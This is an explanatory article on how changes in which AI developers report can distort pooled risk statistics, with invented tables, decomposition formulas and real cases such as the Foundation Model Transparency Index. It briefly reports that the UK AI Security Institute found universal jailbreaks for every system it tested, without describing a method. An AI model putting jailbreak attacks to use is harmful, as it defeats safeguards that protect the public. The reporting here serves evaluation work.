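# How Pooled AI Risk Statistics Can Hide Trends When the Contributing Developers Change

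## What pooled AI risk figures are and who contributes to them

Governments, research institutes and independent evaluators publish regular reports on the risks of advanced AI. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build the systems, and some reports combine several companies' data into an average, a count or a best score without naming the companies. If the contributing companies change between editions, the average can improve even though no company has improved.

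Suppose three developers let an evaluator test their safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The evaluator records the share of test attacks that succeed, so lower is better. It publishes only the average across the three developers. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Developer | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 24% |
| B | 30% | 34% |
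| C | 70% | 75% (not submitted) |
| Published average | 40% | 29% |

In the second year, C does not take part. All three developers have become easier to attack, though the evaluator cannot know this about C. The published average still drops by eleven points, because it now covers two companies instead of three and C had the weakest safeguards. The evaluator calculated both averages correctly, but the second would have risen to about 44% if C had taken part.

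A *pooled figure*, such as the average in the table, is one number computed from several developers' data and published without attributing values to individual developers. A *round* is one edition of a repeated assessment or report, and the *contributor set* is the group of developers whose data enter the pooled figure in that round. When two rounds are compared, a *continuing developer* is present in both, an *entrant* only in the later one, and a *leaver*, like C, only in the earlier one. The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers that build them. Because the frontier moves, a contributor set chosen to represent it will eventually have to change, even if every company cooperates.

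### Why evaluators pool the evidence and leave out the names

Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot see most of what happened before its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, says that outsiders mostly do not know which data developers trained on, what safety problems came up during development, or how the models did on internal tests. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. There are legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. For training data, for example, the report cites intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the models, but adds that silence can also conceal bad practice.

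An evaluator who wants this material therefore has to get it from the companies, but competitors, journalists and regulators could use an embarrassing test result against the company that hands it over. Pooling reduces that risk because readers see the industry's figure, not the company's. Where participation is voluntary, a promise of anonymity may well determine whether the evaluator gets any data. Where the law compels a company to report, anonymity serves a different purpose. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from public-records requests and bars the state from publishing anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

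Few companies develop frontier AI, so one arrival or departure can move a pooled average a lot. If the average covers five contributors, an entrant whose value is 30 points above it raises it by 5 points (30 divided by 6). With five hundred contributors, the same entrant would raise it by about 0.06 points.

### Who publishes such figures

Government testing institutes are one source of pooled risk figures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* aggregates results from the institute's own tests of more than 30 systems to show broad trends, not to compare developers.

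State incident offices will soon be another source of pooled figures. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on serious AI incidents, starting on January 1, 2027. The reports will be anonymized, so readers won't learn which models were involved, according to CalMatters (2025). New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to take incident reports from developers and the public, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That office will also assess large frontier developers and report every year, according to Government Technology. It is not yet clear how far it will name them.

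Among independent evaluators, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, set out the most explicit plan for pooling. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, announced new work to judge regularly whether the frontier industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. METR planned to assess each partner company as a whole instead of a single model, then combine these assessments into a public one for the industry. It would use evidence of real-world impacts, capability tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation, and information requested from the companies. Because that information depends on the companies' cooperation, the coverage of the combined assessment depends a good deal on which companies are partners.

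International scientific panels come last in this chain. They mostly review evidence produced by others, much of it by companies, and they are fairly open about this dependence. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every reference that a for-profit AI company published or for which more than half of the authors work at one. Of the twelve language systems they list as examples, eleven have a reference with an asterisk. A developer's own documentation is often the fullest account of a model, so reviewers would have little to go on if a company stopped publishing.

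The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods themselves. The panel's 40 members, whom the UN convened to give governments a shared scientific assessment, acknowledge that the law requires some disclosures, but find that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". They conclude that without independent testing of the kind that drugs and aircraft undergo, confidence in safety rests largely on developers' goodwill.

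The panel also suggests tracking how AI systems behave after release, partly through anonymized and aggregated usage patterns that developers provide, and it notes that developers have no common standard for producing such statistics. Two companies could therefore both report a rate of harmful requests but define it differently. A panel that cites a pooled number repeats any such inconsistency and can seldom correct it, because it does not have each company's separate figures.

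### How the contributor set shifts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) provides the clearest AI example of a changing set of contributors. It is the third edition of a Stanford-led index that scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. It measures transparency rather than risk, and its average is not strictly a pooled figure because it publishes each company's score. Readers can therefore see which scores make up the average.

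Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and that all four landed in the bottom half. Other assessments also have more developers to draw on. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. These frameworks set out how a developer will test for and limit severe risks. Their number can rise without any existing framework becoming stricter.

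A developer may also decline to take part. For the 2025 index, seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the research team had to prepare reports for six others, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Four of the six were the newcomers, and the other two were Anthropic and Mistral, which earlier editions had covered. Researchers who score public disclosure can fill such gaps from public documents, but an evaluator who needs confidential test results has to leave out any company that does not submit them.

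Companies merge or stop building frontier models. The index covered fourteen companies in 2024 and thirteen in 2025, and since four of the thirteen were new, at least five of the earlier group had left. Their reasons for leaving matter for a risk figure but can't be inferred from the count. If a developer with weak safeguards closes and withdraws its models, the average improves and one fewer dangerous system is in use. The average improves by the same amount if that developer keeps its models running but stops answering the evaluator, even though the danger hasn't changed. A merger is even harder to interpret, because two values become one and the pooled figure moves even if both teams go on working as before.

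Laws can also change which developers contribute. California requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A growing company that passes that threshold between two rounds will start to contribute summaries even if its models and conduct have not changed. This can shift a figure pooled from the summaries but not the same office's incident count, because the company already had to report incidents.

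Finally, a contributor can stay in the set but change what it submits. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States and counts those that involve generative AI. It received 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, more than sixteen times the 2024 total from all sources, and they contained nothing investigators could act on.

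Amazon had been scanning the training data for its models and reporting every match with a database of already known material, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explained after Bloomberg reported the facts. Many readers of the early 2025 numbers would have assumed that the reports were about newly generated images. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, roughly six times that of 2024. This is still a steep rise among the other contributors, but much smaller than the twenty-two-fold rise in the unadjusted totals.

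### Three sources of change in a pooled figure

A pooled figure can change between two rounds for three reasons, only the first of which reflects a change in risk at the developers themselves. First, the developers may have changed, for example by making their models more capable or their safeguards weaker. Second, the figure may cover different developers or give some of them more weight than before. The part of the change that this causes is the *composition effect*. Third, the people who compile the figure may have changed how they count, through a new definition, test or rule about what to report.

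All three causes contributed to the fall in the transparency index's average from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Individual companies' scores fell, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Four low-scoring companies joined the index, and the research team added indicators on how companies acquire data, what they disclose about usage, and how they monitor their models. The two averages alone don't show how much of the 18-point drop came from each cause.

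Even a single company's score can reflect both changes in what it discloses and changes in how it is scored. Stanford HAI attributes the falls in scores to major changes in what companies disclose, and Meta offers direct evidence of one, since it released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4. Mistral's case is less clear. The company submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the research team prepared one for it and scored it against revised indicators. Some of Mistral's 37-point drop may reflect greater secrecy about its models, and some may come from the new indicators or from having no one at Mistral to point the scorers to the right document.

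## Separating change within developers from change in who reports

Anyone who has each developer's score can use only means and shares to calculate how much of a change in the average came from changes in developers' scores and how much came from changes in which developers were included. Suppose an evaluator gives every developer a risk score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more danger, and publishes only the mean.

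| Developer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 68 | left |
| B | 50 | 58 | 64 |
| C | 40 | 48 | 54 |
| D | 30 | 38 | 44 |
| E | not yet in | 10 | 15 |
| F | not yet in | 12 | 17 |
| G | not yet in | 14 | 19 |
| Published mean | 45.0 | 35.4 | 35.5 |

In round 2, A, B, C and D each score 8 points higher than in round 1. In round 3, B, C and D each rise another 6 points, and E, F and G each rise 5. No developer's score falls, but a reader who sees only the bottom row would conclude that risk dropped by about a fifth and then leveled off.

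The mean drops in round 2 because three developers with very low scores join. It then stays flat because A, which had the highest score, leaves, and this almost exactly offsets the increase from the other six developers.

### Splitting the change into three parts

The mean of a set of developers equals the mean of one part of the set plus a correction for the rest. In the earlier round the set consists of continuing developers and leavers, so:

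> earlier mean = continuing mean before + leavers' share × (leavers' mean − continuing mean before)

In the later round it consists of continuing developers and entrants:

> later mean = continuing mean now + entrants' share × (entrants' mean − continuing mean now)

Subtracting the earlier mean from the later one gives the identity:

> change in mean = (continuing mean now − continuing mean before)
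> + entrants' share now × (entrants' mean − continuing mean now)
> + leavers' share before × (continuing mean before − leavers' mean)

The change in the continuing mean is the within-developer change. If every developer counts equally, the entry and exit terms together make up the composition effect. The identity is exact, regardless of why developers joined or left.

Between rounds 1 and 2, the mean for the continuing developers, A to D, rises from 45 to 53, a within-developer change of +8. Three of the seven developers in round 2 are entrants. Their mean is 12, which is 41 points below the continuing developers' mean, so their entry changes the published mean by 3/7 × −41 = −17.6. No developer has left, so the exit term is zero. The total change in the published mean is +8 − 17.6 = −9.6.

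Between rounds 2 and 3, the continuing developers are B to G, because E, F and G now have scores in both rounds. Their mean rises from 30 to 35.5. A was one of seven developers in round 2 and scored 38 points above the mean of the other six, so its exit lowers the pooled mean by 5.4 points.

| | Rounds 1 to 2 | Rounds 2 to 3 | Round 1 directly to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-developer change | +8.0 | +5.5 | +14.0 |
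| Entry | −17.6 | 0 | −18.5 |
| Exit | 0 | −5.4 | −5.0 |
| Change in published mean | −9.6 | +0.1 | −9.5 |

The direct comparison in the last column needs all three terms. Its +14 covers only B, C and D, the developers with scores in both round 1 and round 3, so it is not the sum of 8 and 5.5.

The published mean can be correct even when the composition effect is large. The seven developers in round 2 do average 35.4. If E, F and G are young companies that had no models in round 1, then the average developer has become less dangerous, even though the four older ones have become more dangerous. But E, F and G may have already had models in round 1 and not taken part in the evaluation. Suppose they would have scored 4, 6 and 8 in that round. Then the mean of all seven rose from 28.3 to 35.4 while the published mean fell from 45 to 35.4. The entry term is −17.6 in either case, so the evaluator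 has to find out separately whether the entrants are new to the industry or were already in it but not taking part.

The identity also can't account for how leavers change after they leave. If A had stayed and reached 74, the round 3 mean would have been 41. If A had fixed its problems and dropped to 30, the mean would have been 34.7. The within-developer change of +5.5 describes the six developers that stayed, and they may not be typical. A company that expects a bad result has a reason to skip the round, and if it does, the remaining developers give too favorable a picture.

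### Which benchmark to measure entrants and leavers against

Economists have long had the same problem with productivity, since an industry's average can rise either because its firms improve or because its weakest firms close. Melitz and Polanec (2015) proposed the identity above in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, as a replacement for two established methods that also split a change into contributions from surviving, entering and exiting firms.

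The older methods measure every firm against a single reference level. Griliches and Regev (1995) used the average of the industry's productivity in the two periods, while Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) used its productivity in the first period. This choice changes the results considerably. Although each of the four continuing developers rose by exactly 8 between rounds 1 and 2 of the invented table, their total contribution is about +2.5 under Griliches and Regev's method, and the entrants' is −12.1. Under the method of Foster and her colleagues, the figures are about +4.6 and −14.1.

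The difference arises because A to D make up the whole contributor set in round 1 but only four-sevenths of it in round 2. Using a single reference level includes some of the effect of that shrinking share in the continuing developers' total. Both older methods then split this total further. Foster and her colleagues recover the +8 at that stage, but partly offset it with a separate term of −3.4.

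Melitz and Polanec argue for their version with a simple example in which all firms in an industry are equally productive and improve at the same rate. Some firms close, and identical ones open. This turnover does not affect the industry's growth, so the combined contribution of entry and exit should be zero. Their identity gives zero, but both older methods give a positive number.

Their data on Slovenian manufacturing show that the discrepancy can be large. Between 1995 and 2000, while the country was moving to a market economy, labor productivity rose by about 50 points on their logarithmic scale. Of the 4,580 firms in the 2000 data, 1,903 had entered since 1995, and on average these were less productive than the survivors. Their presence therefore lowered the 2000 average, and Melitz and Polanec put the contribution of entry at −2.3 points. Griliches and Regev's method gives +4.1 and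 Foster and her colleagues' method gives +9.9, because both compare the entrants' productivity in 2000 with a benchmark that includes the much lower productivity of 1995.

The same would happen to AI risk scores in a period when they rise everywhere. Entrants would look riskier relative to their contemporaries than they are, and part of the general rise would be attributed to them. Melitz and Polanec's identity avoids this by comparing entrants with continuing developers in the later round and leavers with continuing developers in the earlier one. Each term is also easy to interpret. The entry term, for example, is the difference between the published mean (here 35.4) and the mean without the entrants (53).

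### When some developers count more than others

So far every developer has counted equally, but many pooled figures give some developers more weight than others. If an evaluator pools all its test attacks and publishes the percentage that succeeded, a developer that received 400 attacks counts four times as much as one that received 100. The identity still holds, as long as "share" means a group's share of the total weight and every mean is a weighted mean. But the continuing term can then change even when no continuing developer's own figure does.

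In the earlier example of A to D, suppose the scores are the percentage of attacks that succeed and the evaluator runs 1,000 attacks in each round.

| Developer | Attacks in round 1 | Success rate | Attacks in round 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 60% | 100 | 68% |
| B | 300 | 50% | 200 | 58% |
| C | 200 | 40% | 300 | 48% |
| D | 100 | 30% | 400 | 38% |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 48% |

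In round 2, the attack success rate rises by 8 percentage points for every developer, but the pooled rate falls by 2 points because the evaluator has moved most of its testing from the weakest safeguards to the strongest.

This is a *Simpson's reversal* in the strict sense, in which a pooled comparison points the opposite way from the same comparison within the groups. People often use the same name for the related effect of entry and exit. In the table of seven developers, though, E, F and G have no score in round 1, so there is no comparison within those groups for the pooled one to reverse.

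The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An evaluator can deal with entrants and leavers by comparing only the developers present in both rounds, which is also one way to publish a trend. That restriction changes nothing in the table of attacks, because all four developers are present in both rounds. The pooled rate still falls by 2 points, and the evaluator has to hold the weights fixed instead.

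The standard method for doing so comes from the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 published a technique for finding what she called the "components of a difference between two rates". *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* traces it to older work on questions such as how much of the gap between two populations' death rates is due to their different age structures. For AI risk figures, developers take the place of age groups. Kitagawa's two-part version has a rate component and a composition component:

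> rate component = sum over developers of (change in rate × average share)
> composition component = sum over developers of (change in share × average rate)

"Average" here means the average of the two rounds. In the table of attacks, every rate rises by 8 percentage points and the average shares add up to one, so the rate component is +8 points. A's share falls by 30 percentage points at an average rate of 64%, which contributes −19.2 points to the composition component. B contributes −5.4, C +4.4 and D +10.2, for a total of −10. Adding the two components gives the observed change of −2 points.

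Public health researchers routinely use the formula. For example, *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses it to separate changes in stillbirth rates within groups of mothers from changes in the mothers' ages and in the frequency of twins and other multiple births. The formula is not limited to death rates. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* gives the general condition that one variable must be the product of two others, one of them usually a composition. Any weighted average of developers' scores meets this condition.

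Kitagawa also described a three-part version, which separately reports the part of a difference that arises because rates and shares changed together. The two-part version divides that interaction equally between rates and composition. Switching versions between reports changes the size of the published components even when the data haven't changed, so an evaluator should use the same version in every report.

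Melitz and Polanec handle weights differently, using a method from Olley and Pakes (1996). They split each round's weighted mean into the plain mean, which counts every firm equally, and a term that is positive when firms with high values also have large weights. For the attacks, the plain mean rises from 45 to 53. The weighting term falls from +5, when the evaluator concentrated on the weakest safeguards, to −5, when it concentrated on the strongest. The two changes are again +8 and −10.

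The two methods agree here because all four rates rise by the same 8 points. When the changes differ, Kitagawa's rate component counts changes at heavily weighted developers more, whereas the change in the plain mean counts every developer equally. The change in the plain mean fits the definition of within-developer change more closely. Kitagawa's component is probably more useful when the weights represent something real, such as each developer's number of users, so that a change at a large developer affects more people.

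Her formula requires a rate for every group at both dates, and a developer that joins between them has no earlier rate. This limitation matters for AI, where contributors come and go. When a figure is weighted and its contributors change, it is practical to remove the effect of entry and exit first, then separate changes in rates from changes in weights among the developers that remain.

The second step can change the result substantially. Surviving firms contributed about 45 of the 50 points of Slovenian productivity growth, but 12 of those 45 came from employment shifting toward the more productive survivors. If Melitz and Polanec had stopped after removing the effects of entry and exit, they would have overstated the improvement inside firms by more than a third.

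Percentage changes introduce weights less visibly. Keiding and Clayton, in a history of these methods, discuss the difference between a ratio of averages and an average of ratios. The mean score of A to D rises from 45 to 53 between rounds 1 and 2, an increase of 17.8%. The average of the four developers' percentage increases is 19.0%, because 8 points is a larger proportional rise for D, which started at 30, than for A, which started at 60. Both numbers are correct, but readers cannot tell which one they have unless the report gives its method.

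### A reversal among AI coding agents

A large example of a Simpson's reversal comes from software. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project that its maintainers can accept, or "merge", or turn down) submitted by five AI coding agents between December 2024 and July 2025. The researchers wanted to know whether pull requests that credited a co-author, which they took as a sign that a human had worked on the change, did better.

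In the pooled data for all five agents, maintainers merged 53.8% of the pull requests that had a co-author line and 79.8% of those without one. The results look very different when broken down by agent.

| Agent | Share of all pull requests | Share with a co-author line | Merged, with the line | Merged, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 14.8% | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
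| Devin | 14.4% | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Cursor | 4.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code | 1.4% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| All five | 100% | 32.0% | 53.8% | 79.8% |

For four of the five agents, maintainers merged pull requests with a co-author line more often than those without one. The gaps are statistically clear only for Copilot, at 41 points, and Devin, at 34. The pooled result comes from Codex, which submitted about two-thirds of all the pull requests, had a high merge rate and hardly ever added the line. Most pull requests without a co-author are therefore Codex's, so the pooled comparison is close to a comparison of Codex with the other four agents.

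The different mix of agents on the two sides dominates the pooled gap of −26 points. Kitagawa's formula, applied to the published rates, attributes roughly −40.5 points to that mix and +14.5 to differences within agents.

This study compares two groups of pull requests, not two dates, so it is not an example of a misleading trend, but the same arithmetic would apply if the two groups were two rounds. The researchers' next step is just as relevant, because they did not accept the breakdown by agent as the final answer.

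They first compared pull requests by the same agent within the same software project, since some projects accept far more than others. Devin's gap shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but Copilot's remained large at 36.2 points. However, many of Copilot's pull requests without a co-author were unfinished drafts with a single commit, which few maintainers would merge regardless of who wrote them. Adjusting for the number of commits cut the gap to 24.4 points. Among pull requests with more than one commit, the gap was only 4.8 points, also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

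After these controls, no agent showed a clear benefit from a co-author. This does not rule out a benefit. Only 38 of Copilot's pull requests without a co-author contained more than one saved change, so the last comparison could reliably have detected only an effect of about 22 points or more. The co-author line is also a poor measure of human work, because Codex and Claude Code often add their own names to it. Yu and colleagues also measured human involvement by whether a human or a bot had written and applied the changes. By that measure, pull requests with human involvement still led by 25 to 49 points, even among those with similar numbers of saved changes.

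Splitting by agent thus corrected one error without establishing a cause, and the same is true of splitting a risk trend by developer. If A's score rises from 60 to 68, A may have weakened its safeguards or submitted a more capable model, or the evaluator may have found better attacks. The within-developer change rules out only one explanation for a trend, that the contributors or their weights changed. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* similarly describes Kitagawa's formula as arithmetic that does not by itself identify any mechanism.

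### The transparency index, company by company

The identity can be applied to real AI companies using the published scores of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index measures disclosure, so a high score is good and a negative change is a worsening, the opposite of the invented table. The unrounded mean fell 17.2 points, from 57.9 for 14 developers in 2024 to 40.7 for 13 in 2025. Stanford HAI had rounded the 2025 mean down to 40.

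Nine companies appear in both editions.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Mean of the nine | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

(One passage in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the scores in the table fit the published mean.)

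The within-developer change is therefore −6.1 points, about a third of the headline drop. The four entrants scored 32 (DeepSeek), 26 (Alibaba), and 14 each (xAI and Midjourney), according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Their mean of 21.5 is almost 28 points below the continuing companies' mean, and they are four of the thirteen companies, so their entry contributes −8.5 points to the overall change.

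The remaining −2.6 points come from the departure of five developers: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI, and a joint project of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow. Their mean 2024 score, calculated by subtracting the scores of the nine continuing companies from the 2024 total, was 62.6, which is 7 points above the mean of those nine. Their scores ranged from 33 for Adept, the lowest of 2024, to 85 for the joint project, the highest. At least two of the departures were not the researchers' choice, since Microsoft declined to take part in 2025 and Stability AI did not reply.

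| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Within-developer change | about +19 | −6.1 |
| Entry | −0.3 | −8.5 |
| Exit | about +2 | −2.6 |
| Change in published mean | +21 | −17.2 |

The year before, turnover had been just as heavy but hardly affected the mean. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported that the mean score rose 21 points overall and 19 points among the eight developers scored both times. Six developers joined, but their mean of 57.5 was within a point of the continuing developers' mean. Cohere and Inflection left. Their scores had averaged about 28, so their exit raised the mean slightly. The number of developers joining and leaving is a poor guide to the composition effect, which depends just as much on how far their scores are from the other developers' scores.

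Six companies have scores in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their mean score was 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. Over the two years, their mean rose about 7 points, while the published mean rose less than 4. The changing set of companies has therefore made the longer-run improvement look smaller and the recent decline look larger.

### Why the −6.1 is itself uncertain

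The nine companies' average did fall by 6.1 points, but the index used a different set of indicators in 2025 than in 2024. Each year's index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of the 2025 indicators, only 9 carried over unchanged, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones.

Many of the revisions made points harder to earn. In 2024 a company could get a point for any clear description of several of its model's capabilities. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. Other revisions made points easier to earn. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and they can earn a point by stating that they lack a piece of information and naming the firm that has it. The revisions probably lowered scores overall, but measuring by how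 much would require scoring the same companies under both sets of indicators.

The share of contacted developers that agreed to submit reports on themselves also fell, from 14 of 19 (74%) in 2024 to 7 of 23 (30%) in 2025. Most of the refusals do not affect the −6.1, because they came from companies outside the group of nine. But two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

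That probably lowered both companies' scores. In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers wrote. A company can disclose something for the first time in its own report, while outside researchers can find only what is already public. Anthropic did go through its draft scores with the researchers at length. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* lists the companies that did this without submitting a report, and Mistral is not among them.

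Without Anthropic and Mistral, the average of the other seven fell from 56.0 to 54.1, only 1.9 points. This may well understate the real decline, because companies that refuse to submit reports may be more secretive in general, and leaving them out would then remove real declines. The researchers tested this on six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as whether the company has released its model's weights, the numerical values that training produces. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others 3.5. Mistral also became less open in a way unrelated to whether it submitted a report. Its flagship model had openly available weights in 2024, but its 2025 flagship was closed.

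With so few companies, any single one can change the result. Leaving out IBM, which gained 31 points, changes the seven companies' mean change from −1.9 to −7.3 points. Among the nine companies, the median change is −6, close to their mean, and seven scored lower than before. The scores are therefore fairly good evidence that most of these companies did worse on the index, but weak evidence of how much less they disclosed.

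The rise in 2024 has a similar weakness, even though the indicators stayed the same that year. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies for reports for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues found that information companies newly disclosed in this process added 14.2 points to the average score. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 in about half a year, although the researchers assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, both times. This is real progress on a transparency index because the public learned more, but on a risk index, a 50-point change for the same model would suggest that the reporting had changed rather than the danger.

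Individual disclosures are easier to compare than scores, because a reader can check whether a company still publishes a given fact. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed the corresponding information for its 2025 flagship model.

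## Choosing a figure that shows what the most capable developers are doing

An evaluator can split a change in the mean into its parts to see how much came from turnover, but the mean may be the wrong figure to publish. Readers of a risk report may want to know what the typical developer is like, how much danger the public faces in total, or how dangerous the worst system is. These questions need different statistics, and entrants do not affect all of these statistics in the same way.

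The seven invented developers show how much the answers can differ. Some of the figures below depend on how many users each developer has. In this example, A has 100 million users in every round, B has 50 million, C has 30 million, D has 20 million, and E, F and G have 10 million each. The last column shows what the round 3 figures would have been if A had kept reporting and reached 74.

| Figure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with A at 74 |
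|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45.0 | 35.4 | 35.5 | 41.0 |
| Median | 45 | 38 | 31.5 | 44 |
| Number scoring 50 or more | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Share scoring 50 or more | 50% | 29% | 33% | 43% |
| Mean weighted by users | 51.5 | 53.3 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| Total exposure (round 1 = 100) | 100 | 119 | 60 | 132 |
| Highest score | 60 | 68 | 64 | 74 |
| Best-so-far line | 60 | 68 | 68 | 74 |

Every developer's score rose each time that developer reported, yet no row rises in both rounds. With A included, every row would have risen between rounds 2 and 3. Choosing the statistic carefully can therefore keep weak entrants from hiding a rise, but none of these figures can correct for the absence of a leading developer.

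### The typical developer

Means and medians describe the typical developer, so they should include new companies as soon as those companies join the industry. But people seldom read a risk report to learn about the typical developer, because a new low-risk company can lower these figures without making A's system any safer.

The median is a poor guide to the frontier even when the contributors stay the same, because it doesn't depend on how high the top scores are. If A had scored 100 in round 2 instead of 68, the median would still have been 38. Statisticians often recommend the median because one extreme value can't move it far, but that doesn't protect it against a change in who reports. Here it does worse than the mean, since it falls in both rounds. In round 3 it lies halfway between G at 19 and D at 44, and no developer scores near it.

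The change in the median also differs from the median of individual developers' changes. Between rounds 1 and 2, the median falls by 7 points, while the median change among the four continuing developers is a rise of 8 points.

### Counts and shares

An evaluator can also count the developers above some level of danger. If that level is 50, the count is two in every round (A and B in the first two, B and C in the third). A reader will probably conclude that nothing happened, even though C has risen above 50 and A dropped out of the count only because it stopped reporting.

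The share is more misleading because adding E, F and G increases its denominator. It drops from 50% to 29% without any developer moving below the line, then rises to 33% because A's departure shrinks the group.

The count has the advantage that entrants below the line don't change it. It works best when the line marks something real, such as a level of capability at which developers have promised stronger safeguards. But it doesn't show changes between crossings, so it stays at two when A rises from 60 to 68 and C rises from 40 to 48.

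Tests of safeguards are a real example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that get a model to comply with a wide range of requests it should refuse. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested, though this took minutes for some systems and many hours for others. The share of systems that its experts could break was therefore 100% throughout, and anyone following only that share would have missed both improvements and failures.

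### Total exposure, and what weights leave out

The natural measure of the public's total exposure is the sum of each developer's score multiplied by its number of users. A new developer always adds to this sum. E, F and G belong in it because people use their systems. In round 2, they lower the plain mean by 17.6 points but raise total exposure by about 3%.

Dividing that sum by the number of users gives the user-weighted mean, which rises slightly in round 2. The entrants have only 13% of the users, but they offset more than three-quarters of the 8-point rise among the other four developers. A's departure then removes 43% of the users from the data. Total exposure appears to halve, although A's 100 million users still use its system. Weighting by use makes a figure less sensitive to small entrants but more sensitive to the loss of a large contributor.

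Multiplying a score by the number of users makes sense only if the score is roughly proportional to the expected harm per user. That assumption may be reasonable for harms that grow with everyday use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It is a poor fit for biological attacks, because an attack needs only one capable and malicious user.

For everyday harms, an evaluator can also survey the public. In a UK AI Security Institute survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so daily. No developer can lower these percentages by declining to take part. They measure use, so an evaluator would need other evidence to estimate harm.

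Weighting by use also gives equally capable systems very different weights. AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities, and Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available. In a use-weighted figure, GPT-5.5 would count heavily and Mythos hardly at all, whereas they would count about equally if the figure were a maximum. A model that a company uses only internally has no public users, so it would get no weight however dangerous it was.

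Open-weight models cause the opposite difficulty because anyone can download their parameters and run the models on private machines, where nobody can count the users.

Weighting developers by computing power is better for tracking the frontier, since those with the most tend to build the most capable systems. But it gives little weight to cheap systems that have caught up. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of short cybersecurity tasks. At advertised prices, the tasks that both models solved every time cost $0.28 each with DeepSeek's model and $12.50 each with Anthropic's.

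Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to computing power, and DeepSeek's model did worse than Opus 4.5 on a long simulated attack. Still, a 45-fold difference in price suggests that if the figure is weighted by computing power, a capable follower could have almost no effect on it.

### The most dangerous system

The highest score measures how dangerous the most dangerous system is. An entrant that scores 80 should raise this figure, and one that scores 10 should have no effect. In the invented data, the highest score rises from 60 to 68. It then drops to 64, but only because A has left and B now has the highest score.

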